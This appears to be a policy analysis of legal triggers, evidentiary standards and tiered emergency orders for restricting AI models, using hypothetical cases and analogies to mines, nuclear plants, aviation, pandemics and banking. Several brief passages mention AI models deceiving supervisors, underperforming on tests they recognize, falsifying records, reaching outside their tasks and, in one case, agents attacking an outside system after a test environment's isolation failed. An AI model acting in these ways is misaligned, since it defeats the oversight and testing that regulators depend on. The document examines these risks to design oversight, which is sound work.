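A duty to warn addresses developers that know about a danger but delay reporting it. It should require them to contact a named government office within the short deadlines that serious incidents call for, and to report what they don't yet know as well as what they do. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. That would cover the Medicare breach, but a law should also cover warnings like the one about Astra, where nothing has happened yet.

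A duty to report works better if honesty doesn't make the company's position worse. Under Lieu's bill, voluntary disclosure of a violation is only one of several factors that the Secretary must consider when setting a fine. It would be better to rule out fines for late discoveries and honest mistakes that the developer reports on time. That protection should not cover recklessness, and it should never prevent the government from restricting a dangerous model. The bill sensibly exempts non-public information that companies submit under it from freedom of information laws, so a frank report would be less likely to reach a competitor.

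Even this protection will not reassure companies if one phone call can take a product offline worldwide. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the Fable order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected.

A warning alone should allow only an inspection or an easily reversible measure lasting perhaps 72 hours. Cutting off every customer should not count as reversible, because restoring the service can't undo harm such as a missed hospital treatment. When Fable went offline, a British MP pointed out that hospitals had been using it.

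| Warning | What officials could check first | What the warning alone should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon on Fable 5, 11 June | Whether weaker public models can do the same | Government tests and a temporary block on security-related requests |
| OpenAI on Astra, 7 August | Whether the riskier internal work has stopped | An inspection and independent tests |
| OpenAI on the Medicare portal, 10 September | Whether its agents can still reach outside systems | Preserving the logs and inspecting the test controls |
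| Northlake on Heron, 9 March | Whether the logs show a customer probing the grid | Suspending the customer and restricting Heron's hacking abilities |

The measures in the table can take effect before the inspection ends. This addresses the main objection, which is that an attack may be hours away and an inspection may take too long. In the Heron case, suspending the customer on 9 March might have prevented the blackout. But an attacker with several accounts could have carried on, so the temporary limit on hacking should apply to everyone. If an intelligence agency has strong secret evidence that even this limit would not stop an attack, the minister should have to present it to a judge, by telephone if necessary, before ordering a full shutdown.

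The restriction should end after 72 hours unless officials have found their own evidence to justify a longer order. Otherwise, a minister could renew it every three days because of the same phone call. Companies that warn about somebody else's model should have to hand over their evidence and declare any financial interest, and the law should punish anyone who knowingly gives a false warning.

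## How sure must the authority be before it acts?

When Northlake warns the minister on 9 March, nobody knows whether the customer probing the grid is a saboteur or a security researcher working without permission. If the minister waits to find out, the blackout may come first. But if the minister shut down a model after every such warning, most of those models would be harmless. The statute's evidentiary standard determines how sure the minister must be before acting.

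### Five standards

The table lists five standards from weakest to strongest and shows when the minister could first meet each one for the claim that somebody is using Heron to attack the grid.

| Standard | What the minister needs | When the minister would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible risk | Some reliable evidence that the danger is real, even if it is unlikely | 1 March, when the laboratory reports what Heron can do |
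| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Specific facts that point to this danger, even if an innocent explanation fits them equally well | 9 March, when Northlake reports the customer |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Facts that would lead a sensible person to accept that the danger exists, though that person may turn out to be wrong | 10 March, if officials check the logs and find code for opening the grid's circuit breakers |
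| More likely than not | A probability above 50%, after weighing the evidence on both sides | 12 March, when the power fails |
| A finding that the event has occurred | Evidence that the attack has already happened | 14 March, when investigators match the attack to the logs |

Only "more likely than not" corresponds to a number. It is the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits, and American lawyers call it a preponderance of the evidence. People can honestly disagree about what the other phrases mean, so a statute that uses them should give examples.

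A law that lets the minister act only after finding that something has occurred may still not specify how sure the minister must be. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has this problem, since it requires a past incident but sets no standard for proving one.

A minister considering an order to prevent future harm may be unsure about the present, such as whether Heron can take over a grid controller, and about the future, such as whether anyone will try. Laboratory tests can settle the first question but not the second. Sobel's amendment deals with them separately, by requiring both reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise exists and a "reasonable likelihood" of disaster. This is better than a single phrase like "credible risk", which would let a minister make up for weak evidence about the present with a frightening prediction.

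### When an order is worth its cost

A calculation shows how likely a disaster has to be before an order makes sense. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm an order would prevent, and *C* the cost of the order, which society pays whether or not the danger was real.

Without an order, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With an order, it is *C* plus the harm that the order fails to prevent, or *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*. The order is therefore worth making when:

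*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*)

Suppose that suspending Heron would cost Northlake and its customers $500 million, and that an attack on the national grid would do $100 billion of damage. The order would prevent only half of that damage, because the attacker has other tools. The threshold is therefore a 1% chance of an attack, which is $500 million divided by $50 billion. If the minister thinks the chance is 2%, the order is worth making, even though no attack would have come in 98 out of 100 such cases.

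| Order | Cost | Harm | Share prevented | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Heron before an attack on the grid | $500 million | $100 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Suspend Osprey on Tuesday morning, after $5 million in port losses | $20 million | $145 million still to come | 90% | 15% |
| Suspend Heron after a thief has copied the weights | $500 million | $100 billion | 0.5% | 100% |

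The Osprey order needs much better evidence because the ports have far less to lose. The order after the theft is not worth making even if the minister is certain that the thief will attack, because it does almost nothing to stop the thief.

A US federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion without using a formula in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976), a case about lead in petrol. The court held that danger can come from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser one. It added that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm. In the formula, doubling *H* likewise halves the minimum probability.

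### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's result depends heavily on the damage estimate. If a grid attack could do anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion in damage, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 0.1%. An official who wants an order can justify one by assuming a bigger disaster. At $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough, and nobody can estimate a chance that small for something that has never happened. Legislators should keep the formula out of the statute and make the minister publish the evidence for the likelihood and size of the harm. The D.C. Circuit gave regulators a lot of freedom to assess risks but did not let them act on "hunches or wild guesses".

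An order can also do harm that nobody included in *C*. *MTBE* (McGarity, 2019) describes how refiners replaced lead with the chemical MTBE in the 1980s and 1990s. It was cheap and reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks into groundwater. Congress had partly foreseen this kind of problem and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find, before banning an additive, that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. But on its face the requirement applied only to bans, and EPA had limited the use of lead without banning it. Customers who lose Heron might move to an open-weight model with no safeguards at all, so a minister should have to consider what they will use instead, even if the order only restricts Heron.

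False alarms also do harm, partly by weakening the response to the next emergency. If the government suspends three harmless models in a year, developers will give fewer warnings and may comply with the fourth order more slowly.

The formula also assumes the minister must decide now, when the minister could often wait for more information. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attack is coming, and a test will show by tomorrow whether it is. Waiting avoids the $500 million cost of an order in the 95% of cases where there is no attack, which saves $475 million on average. But a real attack might arrive before the test result. If there is a 10% chance of that, waiting costs an average of $250 million in harm that an order would have prevented, so the minister should wait. If the chance is 30%, waiting costs $750 million and the minister should act. The two choices are equally good at 19%.

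How soon the harm could come may matter as much as how likely it is. A statute could require the minister to explain why the order can't wait for the next obvious piece of evidence.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1 in 200 models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Most of the models it flags will be safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The table shows the results for an imaginary batch of 20,000 models.

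| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by one test | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 81 | About 50 | 62% |

About 11 in 12 models that fail the first test are safe. The test is still useful because a failure raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to 8%, but 8% is far below "more likely than not". A second failure raises the probability above 50%.

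The 8% is the probability that the model is dangerous, whereas the 1% threshold for suspending Heron was a probability of disaster, and a dangerous model doesn't always cause one. Suppose 1 in 20 dangerous models would cause the $100 billion disaster if the minister did nothing. The probability of disaster would then be about 0.4% after one positive test, which is too low to justify the order, and about 3% after two, which is high enough. The second test can be quick, since AISI's simulated network attack typically took the newest Astra model 15 hours.

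The chance that a model is dangerous after it tests positive depends heavily on what share of all models is dangerous, which nobody knows. If the share were 1 in 20, a single positive result would mean a 49% chance of danger. A positive result should therefore worry a minister more when there was already reason to suspect the model than when it comes from routine screening.

The 62% figure is also correct only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is seldom true of real tests. Two laboratories may use the same leaked questions, so a harmless model that has memorized the answers appears dangerous in both tests. If the second test also flagged half of the safe models that the first had wrongly flagged, a model with two positive results would have only a 14% chance of being dangerous. A second test with exactly the same errors as the first would leave the probability at 8%. Shared flaws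 can also hide danger, because a model that recognizes tests and underperforms on them might pass them all.

Several warnings may rest on the same evidence. In June, Amazon's chief executive and at least five other companies contacted US officials before the order against Anthropic. If they were all worried about the same jailbreak, the officials had only one piece of evidence, repeated several times. The minister should find out where each warning came from before counting it as separate evidence.

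Evidence of different kinds is more convincing than evidence of one kind. The laboratory's finding and Northlake's warning are stronger together than two laboratory tests would be, because the same mistake is unlikely to explain both. An error in the laboratory's replica of the grid might make Heron look more capable than it is, but it could not cause a suspicious customer to appear in Northlake's logs.

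### Imminent danger in American mines

Mine inspectors have had an emergency power for more than 50 years. Under *Title 30* of the U.S. Code, an inspector who "finds that an imminent danger exists" must order people out of the affected part of the mine, even if the operator has broken no rule. The operator gets no hearing first. It has 30 days to challenge the order before a review commission, and neither the commission nor the courts can suspend it in the meantime.

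Although "finds" is a strong word, the inspector only has to find a danger, and nobody needs to have been hurt. The danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it.

*Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), a decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, shows the limits of this power. The company used two 20-ton loading vehicles, each with a large blind spot. An inspector had a miner walk alongside one while it was parked, and the driver could not see the miner for 24 feet. The inspector ordered both vehicles out of the mine. An earlier inspector had investigated the same complaint and issued no order.

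The commission accepted the measurements but overturned the order, because the tests did not reflect how people worked. The company had recently fitted brighter lights, put flashing lights on smaller vehicles and banned parking in the main tunnels. The vehicles had been in about 15 accidents since 1985, and none had caused an injury that kept anyone off work. The commission explained that an inspector does not need to calculate the probability of an accident, but the threat must be impending. A hazard that could eventually kill someone belongs under the Act's slower procedures.

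A test of an AI model with its safeguards switched off has the same limitation as the test on the parked vehicle.

The Fourth Circuit (1974), another federal appeals court, upheld an order against a mining company that had already withdrawn its miners voluntarily. The court considered what would happen "if normal mining operations were permitted to proceed". Under the same approach, voluntarily taking a model offline would not prevent an order, because the developer might put it back the next day. Permanent safeguards, however, would count in the developer's favour.

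In the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc.* (2015), an inspector found methane in a hole in the roof of a coal mine. Methane becomes explosive at a concentration of 5%, and his detector read higher. Two other people got the same result with their own detectors. The three readings made a broken detector very unlikely, but they could not show whether anything would ignite the gas.

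The commissioners upheld the order by three votes to two. Two of the three thought that explosive methane was enough by itself to justify an order wherever miners worked or travelled. The third relied on a supply vehicle that could give off sparks and might have driven under the gas. The commission left open whether a dangerous condition is enough without a likely cause of disaster. Legislators face the same choice when they decide whether an AI system's dangerous capability is enough without a likely attacker.

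The mine's operator cleared the methane within 20 minutes, and the dissenting commissioners thought this showed there had been no emergency. The deciding commissioner judged the inspector by what the inspector knew at the time. The gas had exceeded his detector's range, so he could not tell how much there was or how long it would take to clear. The government had to show that the inspector's conclusion was more likely than not reasonable, which is easier than showing that an explosion was likely.

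Courts should treat AI orders the same way. Otherwise ministers would wait too long to act, worried that a judge with six months of extra evidence would condemn a sensible decision.

### "Adequate evidence" for nuclear orders

A company can normally contest an order from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it takes effect. But the commission can put an order into effect immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if someone has deliberately broken the rules. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, lets the company object that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

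The company must produce evidence for its objection. The commission's staff must then persuade a presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports both the order and the need for it to take effect immediately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) cites a definition of adequate evidence as reliable, probative and substantial "(but not preponderant)". The staff can therefore win even if the probability that their claims are true is below 50%, but they need more than a rumour. This standard is close to reasonable grounds to believe on the scale above.

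The speed of the review partly makes up for the low standard. The officer generally has to decide within 15 days and can hear witnesses and let the other side question them. In an AI case, the Northlake engineer who ran a suspicious-looking test could explain it in person. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the company would first have to appeal to the same Secretary who issued the order.

The procedure still favours the regulator heavily. The officer can't suspend the order during the challenge, and even if the officer rules for the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide. This may be reasonable for a reactor, but a developer with a single product could lose most of its customers before it won its case.

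### Leaded petrol and action before proof

In 1973 EPA told refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The law allowed this if an additive's emissions "will endanger" public health. About 90% of the lead in the air came from cars, but people also took in lead from food, and some children ate old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from, so EPA could not isolate the effect of petrol.

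The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. A smaller panel of judges set the limits aside in December 1974 as arbitrary and capricious, according to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court restored them in 1976 by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it changes course and misses, so a law about danger must allow action before the harm occurs. If the government had to wait for certainty, it could often only react. The court allowed EPA to draw conclusions from imperfect data and suspected connections, as long as the agency explained them rationally.

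The case is good support for acting on incomplete evidence, but weaker support for an emergency order. EPA had spent nearly three years on the rules. It published three reports on the health effects of lead, held public hearings in three cities and invited comments several times. It also reduced lead gradually. The court cited a similar case in which a company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The judges in that case acted on an unproven theory that the waste caused cancer, but because the risk was somewhat remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop. In both cases, the government compensated for its uncertainty with a slower remedy, which a minister facing an attack on Friday cannot do.

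Judges also find this kind of decision hard to review. ELR's *Precautionary Controls* treated the close vote and long opinions as signs that courts had difficulty with government action against future harm. The majority gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the law, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Congress should therefore state the standard for AI orders plainly rather than rely on courts to defer to an agency's reading.

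### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a much more urgent decision in March 2019. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189 people. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new, and nobody yet knew why either had crashed.

By 12 March, China, India and the European regulator had moved to ban flights of the Boeing 737 Max. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused. It had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft, and it said foreign regulators had given it no data that would justify action, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. FAA Reaffirms Safety of Boeing 737 Max* (2019). The European regulator banned the flights while acknowledging that it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause.

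The regulators mainly disagreed about what to do while the evidence was missing. The FAA required a reason to ground the aircraft, whereas the Europeans required one to let it fly. A statute can make this choice in advance by stating who has to prove what.

Canada joined some 40 other countries in grounding the Boeing 737 Max on 13 March, citing satellite data that showed "possible but unproven similarities" between the crashes, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reported. The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, after receiving better satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the new information brought the Ethiopian flight "closer to Lion Air", according to AP's *FAA relents, says it grounded 737 Max jets based on new data*.

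Even then, the FAA had no proof. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on "some similarities" that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". On the scale above, this amounts to reasonable grounds to suspect. The order allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights and let airlines apply to move empty aircraft for storage or repair.

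Investigators later found that the same flight-control software had contributed to both crashes, so the early groundings were right. This does not prove that the Europeans had the better rule, because it would sometimes ground a safe aircraft. But their rule was the better bet, because airlines could rebook many passengers on other aircraft, while another crash might have killed more than 150 people.

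The number of countries that acted was not strong evidence, because many of them probably had the same news reports and satellite data, and some may have acted because others did. If ten governments restrict an AI model in one week, the eleventh should ask them for their data before treating the restrictions as ten separate warnings.

### Proof first or precaution first

People who want proof before the government acts point out that a shutdown is certain to do harm, while the disaster may never happen. They also distrust officials who can act on suspicion, because a government can suspect any company it dislikes. The June order against Anthropic supports both points, since it was apparently a false alarm and fell on a company already in dispute with the government. The same worry leads the Cato Institute to demand objective and verifiable findings.

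People who favor precaution reply that proof may arrive only with the disaster. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prepare for plausible threats without waiting for certainty, since experts may not agree about them until an emergency is dangerously close. In one of their scenarios, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research. The system mostly behaves well, but it is nearly able to deceive the scientists who supervise it, and the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. More testing would not resolve this, so a government that insisted on proof would never act.

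This argument works better for preparation than for shutdowns. An emergency drill costs little, so a plausible threat is reason enough to hold one. Suspending a major model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and almost every danger that a serious researcher has described counts as plausible. Precaution can also be a reason not to suspend a model, because hospitals and network defenders may depend on it.

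Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different cases. If a false alarm means three weeks without a useful product and a missed emergency means a national blackout, precaution is clearly right. If officials can extend a mistaken order indefinitely and the feared disaster is vague, requiring proof is the better rule. A legislature can reduce the disagreement by limiting how long a mistaken order can last.

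### Orders that lapse unless the evidence improves

An authority could act on weak evidence for a few days and then need stronger evidence to continue:

> (1) The Minister may make an emergency order for up to 72 hours on reasonable grounds to suspect that a trigger in this Act is met.
>
> (2) The Minister may extend the order to a total of 14 days on reasonable grounds to believe that the trigger is met, relying on evidence obtained after the order began.
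>
> (3) Only the High Court may extend the order further, and only if it is more likely than not that the trigger is met.

The rising standard applies to the facts in the trigger, such as whether Heron can attack a grid and whether its safeguards would prevent an attack. Investigators can find out more about these facts in 72 hours, but they may never be able to say how likely an attack is. The minister would never have to show that a disaster was more likely than not, because a 1% chance can justify an order.

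Shortening an order reduces both its cost and the harm it prevents. If a 14-day suspension costs $500 million, a three-day suspension costs about $107 million but prevents only three days' worth of attacks. The advantage of a shorter order comes from what officials learn while it is in force. If they discover on the third day that the danger isn't real, they save the other $393 million.

An automatic expiry date would depart from older law. Mine orders and immediately effective nuclear orders don't expire automatically, and the FAA's order, which lasted 20 months, was to stay in force until the agency changed or withdrew it. But mine inspectors can often check a repair the same day, and aviation regulators have decades of experience with crashes. A government with little experience of judging AI models is more likely to get its first order wrong, and an expiry date forces it to check.

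The June order against Anthropic would have had to pass such a check by 15 June. Comparing Fable with weaker models would probably have ended the order then, about two weeks before the government lifted the controls. The 737 MAX order would have stayed in force, since evidence of a shared cause kept growing.

The Heron case is more worrying. An order made on the morning of 9 March would expire on the morning of 12 March, the day of the blackout. Officials could have extended it to 23 March if they had used the three days to read Northlake's logs, but if they had spent that time arguing about who was in charge, the order would have lapsed just before the attack. A short order is safe only when the government has investigators ready to start at once.

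The developer might also delay access to its logs until the order expires, so the law should pause the time limit while a developer is obstructing the investigation. Ministers might try to get around the limit by letting an order lapse and making an identical one the next morning. A new order should therefore require new evidence, and the court should be able to cancel one that only restates the old evidence.

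The system in Wasil and colleagues' scenario remains a problem because stronger evidence might never appear. A court shouldn't extend an order forever just because a model might be hiding something, since any capable model might be. But if officials have found specific signs of deception, such as falsified records, the court could treat them as evidence that the developer's tests are unreliable. The developer would then need another way to show that its controls work.

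## Should triggers come in tiers, and should crossing one compel action?

If a law permits only a full suspension, then after Northlake's warning on 9 March the minister must either cut off every Heron customer or do nothing. With tiers, the minister could limit Heron's hacking abilities that morning and suspend Heron only if the evidence grew stronger. Each tier pairs a trigger and an evidentiary standard with the measures they permit.

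Companies already take partial measures of this kind. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the results. Google did not have to withdraw Gemini itself.

### What a milder measure adds

An order is worth making when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose the danger is an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. Throttling Heron (slowing it down or rationing its use) costs $20 million and prevents 20% of the harm. Shutting it down costs $500 million and prevents 50%.

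Throttling would prevent $20 billion of damage if an attack were certain, so it is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above 0.1%. A shutdown is worth its cost above 1% if the only alternative is doing nothing. But it costs $480 million more than throttling and would prevent $30 billion more damage, so it is the better of the two only above 1.6%.

| Probability of attack | Net benefit of throttling | Net benefit of shutdown | Best choice |
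|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −$10 million | −$475 million | Do nothing |
| 0.5% | $80 million | −$250 million | Throttle |
| 1.2% | $220 million | $100 million | Throttle |
| 3% | $580 million | $1 billion | Shut down |

A minister who could only order a shutdown would do nothing at 0.5% and would go too far at 1.2%.

These results depend on the milder measure working. Throttling would hamper a criminal who needs millions of requests to run a fraud, but taking over a grid controller might require only 200. If throttling prevented only 1% of the damage, it would not be worth doing until the probability reached 2%, and by then a shutdown would be much better. Disabling Heron's hacking abilities would probably suit the grid case. A statute should therefore offer several mild measures and let the minister choose among them.

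A legislature should leave out any tier that would never be the best choice. Suppose the minister could also block new customers, which would cost $300 million and prevent 30% of the harm. This would beat throttling only above 2.8%, when a shutdown would already beat both.

Acting at very low probabilities also creates a political problem. If the probability of an attack were exactly 0.1% each time, the government would issue about 1,000 throttling orders for every real attack. Together they would cost $20 billion, as much as throttling would save in the one real attack, and the public would see 999 false alarms. Even the mildest tier therefore needs some limit on repeated use.

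### The AI Kill Switch Act offers a menu

Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, which include throttling, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The backup could be the most important item on the list. If customers could switch to an earlier version of Heron, and this cut the cost of a shutdown from $500 million to $200 million, the threshold above which a shutdown beats throttling would fall from 1.6% to 0.6%. A government that makes companies prepare backups can therefore justify strong action on weaker evidence.

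Lieu does not tie these measures to different levels of danger. After any covered incident, the Secretary can order any proportionate action, whether the system hid a log entry or killed 10 people. A court can enforce the proportionality requirement, but a developer cannot tell in advance which measure to expect.

Throttling is also missing from the shorter list of actions that every company must be able to carry out. That list does include suspending a "use pattern", which could mean blocking every request that looks like an attack on a power grid but no others. The Secretary could probably order throttling too, since the order clause is not limited to the shorter list. But a company that had not already built the controls could not start throttling on short notice.

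### China's two scales

China separates warnings about a coming emergency from responses to one that has begun. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025) describes the two four-level scales in the national plan of February 2025. The warning scale runs from blue, for a possible general threat, to red, for an imminent and highly dangerous one. The response scale assigns general events to counties, larger ones to cities and the two gravest levels to provinces, with the central government directing the most serious responses itself. The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) likewise divides natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four levels, mainly by their harm to society and how far their effects reach.

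The plan's text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, requires officials to monitor AI security, among other things. Once they issue a warning, the authorities may stop work, production or transport before anything has happened. They must lift the warning promptly once the danger has passed. If they judge that an event is about to occur, they must start the emergency response without waiting for it.

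A similar warning scale would fill the main gap in Lieu's bill, which permits orders only after an incident. But the Chinese plan leaves the exact conditions for each national response level to more specialized plans, so it does not specify when an AI incident reaches Level I.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee has gone further with a guide for generative AI services that sets out ten categories of incident. It ranks severity partly by the importance of the affected services and data and by business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Providers report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and the rest routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Level 1 is the most severe in the national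 plan, so presumably all but the lowest level require immediate reports. The criteria mostly measure how bad an incident has become, so they are little help with a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, covers abilities a model has but has not used. Zhang and colleagues say it calls for more protection and oversight as a model approaches its "yellow lines", while its "red lines" can lead to limits on further development or release.

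Chinese regulators used a partial measure in early 2026, after companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators then restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. Nobody could have recalled every copy of a free program, but the government could control what its own staff installed. Any list of measures should include restricting government use, because it works even when the developer can't help.

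### Plant readings and nuclear emergencies

American nuclear plants have the most precise tiers of any scheme here. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Emergency Classification* defines four classes of emergency. Each plant must prepare what the NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* calls "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing the plant in a class. These triggers include instrument readings, so staff can check a gauge instead of debating whether a situation is an emergency.

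In NEI (2012), the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, explains how plants choose these triggers. The metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment structure are three barriers that keep radioactive material inside a reactor. The class depends largely on how many of them have failed or might fail. It can also depend on the radiation dose at the plant's boundary, measured as a share of the dose at which federal guides call for protecting the public. The table simplifies a description that the institute's drafting team wrote to help develop the triggers. The regulator has not endorsed that description as a set of definitions.

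| Class | Barriers | Possible dose at the boundary | What the class sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | None need have failed | No release that needs a response outside the plant | Staff get ready |
| Alert | Cladding or cooling system lost or at risk | More than 1% of the federal level | Emergency teams stand by and outside authorities get updates |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or at risk | More than 10% | Response centres open and monitoring teams go out |
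| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or at risk | More than 100% | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

A plant can skip lower emergency classes. If a reactor that is running or still hot loses all AC power for more than 15 minutes, the plant goes straight to a Site Area Emergency, because studies had found that long power losses contribute heavily to the risk of core damage. The guidance for ANO, a plant in Arkansas, also gives staff no more than 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the conditions are present and someone has recognized them.

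Most emergency declarations at nuclear plants fall in the lower classes. In 2013 American plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts, and nothing more serious, according to UCS's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. An Unusual Event mainly gets people ready to respond. If each declaration closed a reactor, that many would be intolerable.

A regulator could count an AI system's barriers in the same way. These might be the safeguards that block dangerous requests, the monitoring that detects misuse and the developer's ability to stop the system. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many of the safeguards were missing and the usual monitoring was off, though OpenAI could still stop the agents. With two of the three barriers gone, the test would have ranked as equivalent to a Site Area Emergency before the attack began. OpenAI was relying on a fourth barrier, the isolation of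 the test environment, but that had failed by 8 July.

The comparison with nuclear plants has two limits. A pressure gauge gives much the same reading whoever looks at it, whereas a model's refusal rate depends on who wrote the requests. Nuclear plants also classify their own emergencies, which works well enough when the lowest class leads to a phone call and some extra staff, but an AI developer that might lose its main product would have a strong reason to pick a lower class.

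### A second level for pandemics

For years the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare only one level of emergency, a "public health emergency of international concern". Its expert committee was divided over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General waited until 30 January to declare one. Many governments still did little until 11 March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the WHO's rules.

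In 2024 WHO's members agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect for most of them in September 2025. It covers an infectious disease that is spreading widely between countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid and coordinated international action. Because high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. The Director-General must consider the higher level whenever declaring the lower one, and can declare both on the same day.

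The reform addresses governments that ignored the January declaration, but not the week the committee lost before it. Some countries proposed an earlier, milder alert that might have helped with that delay, but the final text did not include it. For AI, the lower tier is more urgent to get right than the higher one, because a few days may determine whether an order does any good.

WHO's new level also has few legal consequences of its own, because its recommendations to governments are not binding at either level. The stronger label may still persuade some governments to act. An AI statute can do better by giving the ordering authority additional powers at each higher tier.

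### When regulators have to act

WHO and nuclear declarations prompt other people to respond, but American banking law compels the regulator itself to act. Congress introduced "prompt corrective action" in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open in the 1980s while their losses grew. The law sorts banks by their capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public insurance fund have to. The table uses the simplest of several capital ratios.

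| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special steps |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on some ways of attracting deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulators must also take further steps, such as making the bank raise capital |
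| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, on a slightly different measure | Regulators must normally take over or close the bank within 90 days |

Regulators can depart from even the strictest duty, the 90-day rule, if they document why another course would better protect the insurance fund.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in June 2011. It found that every failed bank that had gone through the process since 2008 because of falling capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through it. Officials still credited the process with encouraging banks to raise capital and making closures more orderly.

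Compulsion may still have helped. Without it, regulators might have waited even longer, and the comparison leaves out banks that recovered. But a duty to act cannot help much if the signal comes too late, and the auditors thought late signals were the main problem. Trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls, so the bank may be beyond saving by the time it crosses the capital threshold.

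The problem recurred in March 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank, which still counted as well capitalized when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed it the next morning.

### Late signals in AI

Totals of deaths and damage are the AI triggers most like bank capital. In the Osprey example, losses reached Lieu's $100 million threshold after two-thirds of the damage had happened. Requiring the Secretary to act at that point, by replacing "may" with "must", would not have undone any of that damage. A theft can be discovered even later, since an intruder may go unnoticed for years.

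Test results come earlier but go out of date. A laboratory might find in January that a model cannot attack a power grid, but by June customers might have connected it to tools that let it do so. A rule that compels action only when a test score crosses a threshold would not take effect unless someone repeated the test. Signs that a developer's controls are weakening may be more useful. They include a failed repair, disabled monitoring and agents that keep accessing systems outside their tasks.

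The banking auditors could test their alternative indicators against a long list of failed banks. They found that measures of loan quality and ready cash helped to predict failure, and flagged banks that had failed without going through the process. AI has had too few disasters for a similar study, so nobody yet knows which indicator should compel a shutdown. A regulator can start collecting near misses now and check later which signs came before the serious incidents.

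The duty to act should therefore be strictest where acting by mistake does little harm. When evidence meets the lowest tier, officials should have to preserve the records and send inspectors, because doing this needlessly is a minor burden and refusing to look is hard to defend. At the middle tier, the minister should have to impose a restriction or give written reasons for not doing so, much as bank regulators must when they depart from the 90-day rule. At the top tier, the minister should remain free to decide whether to act.

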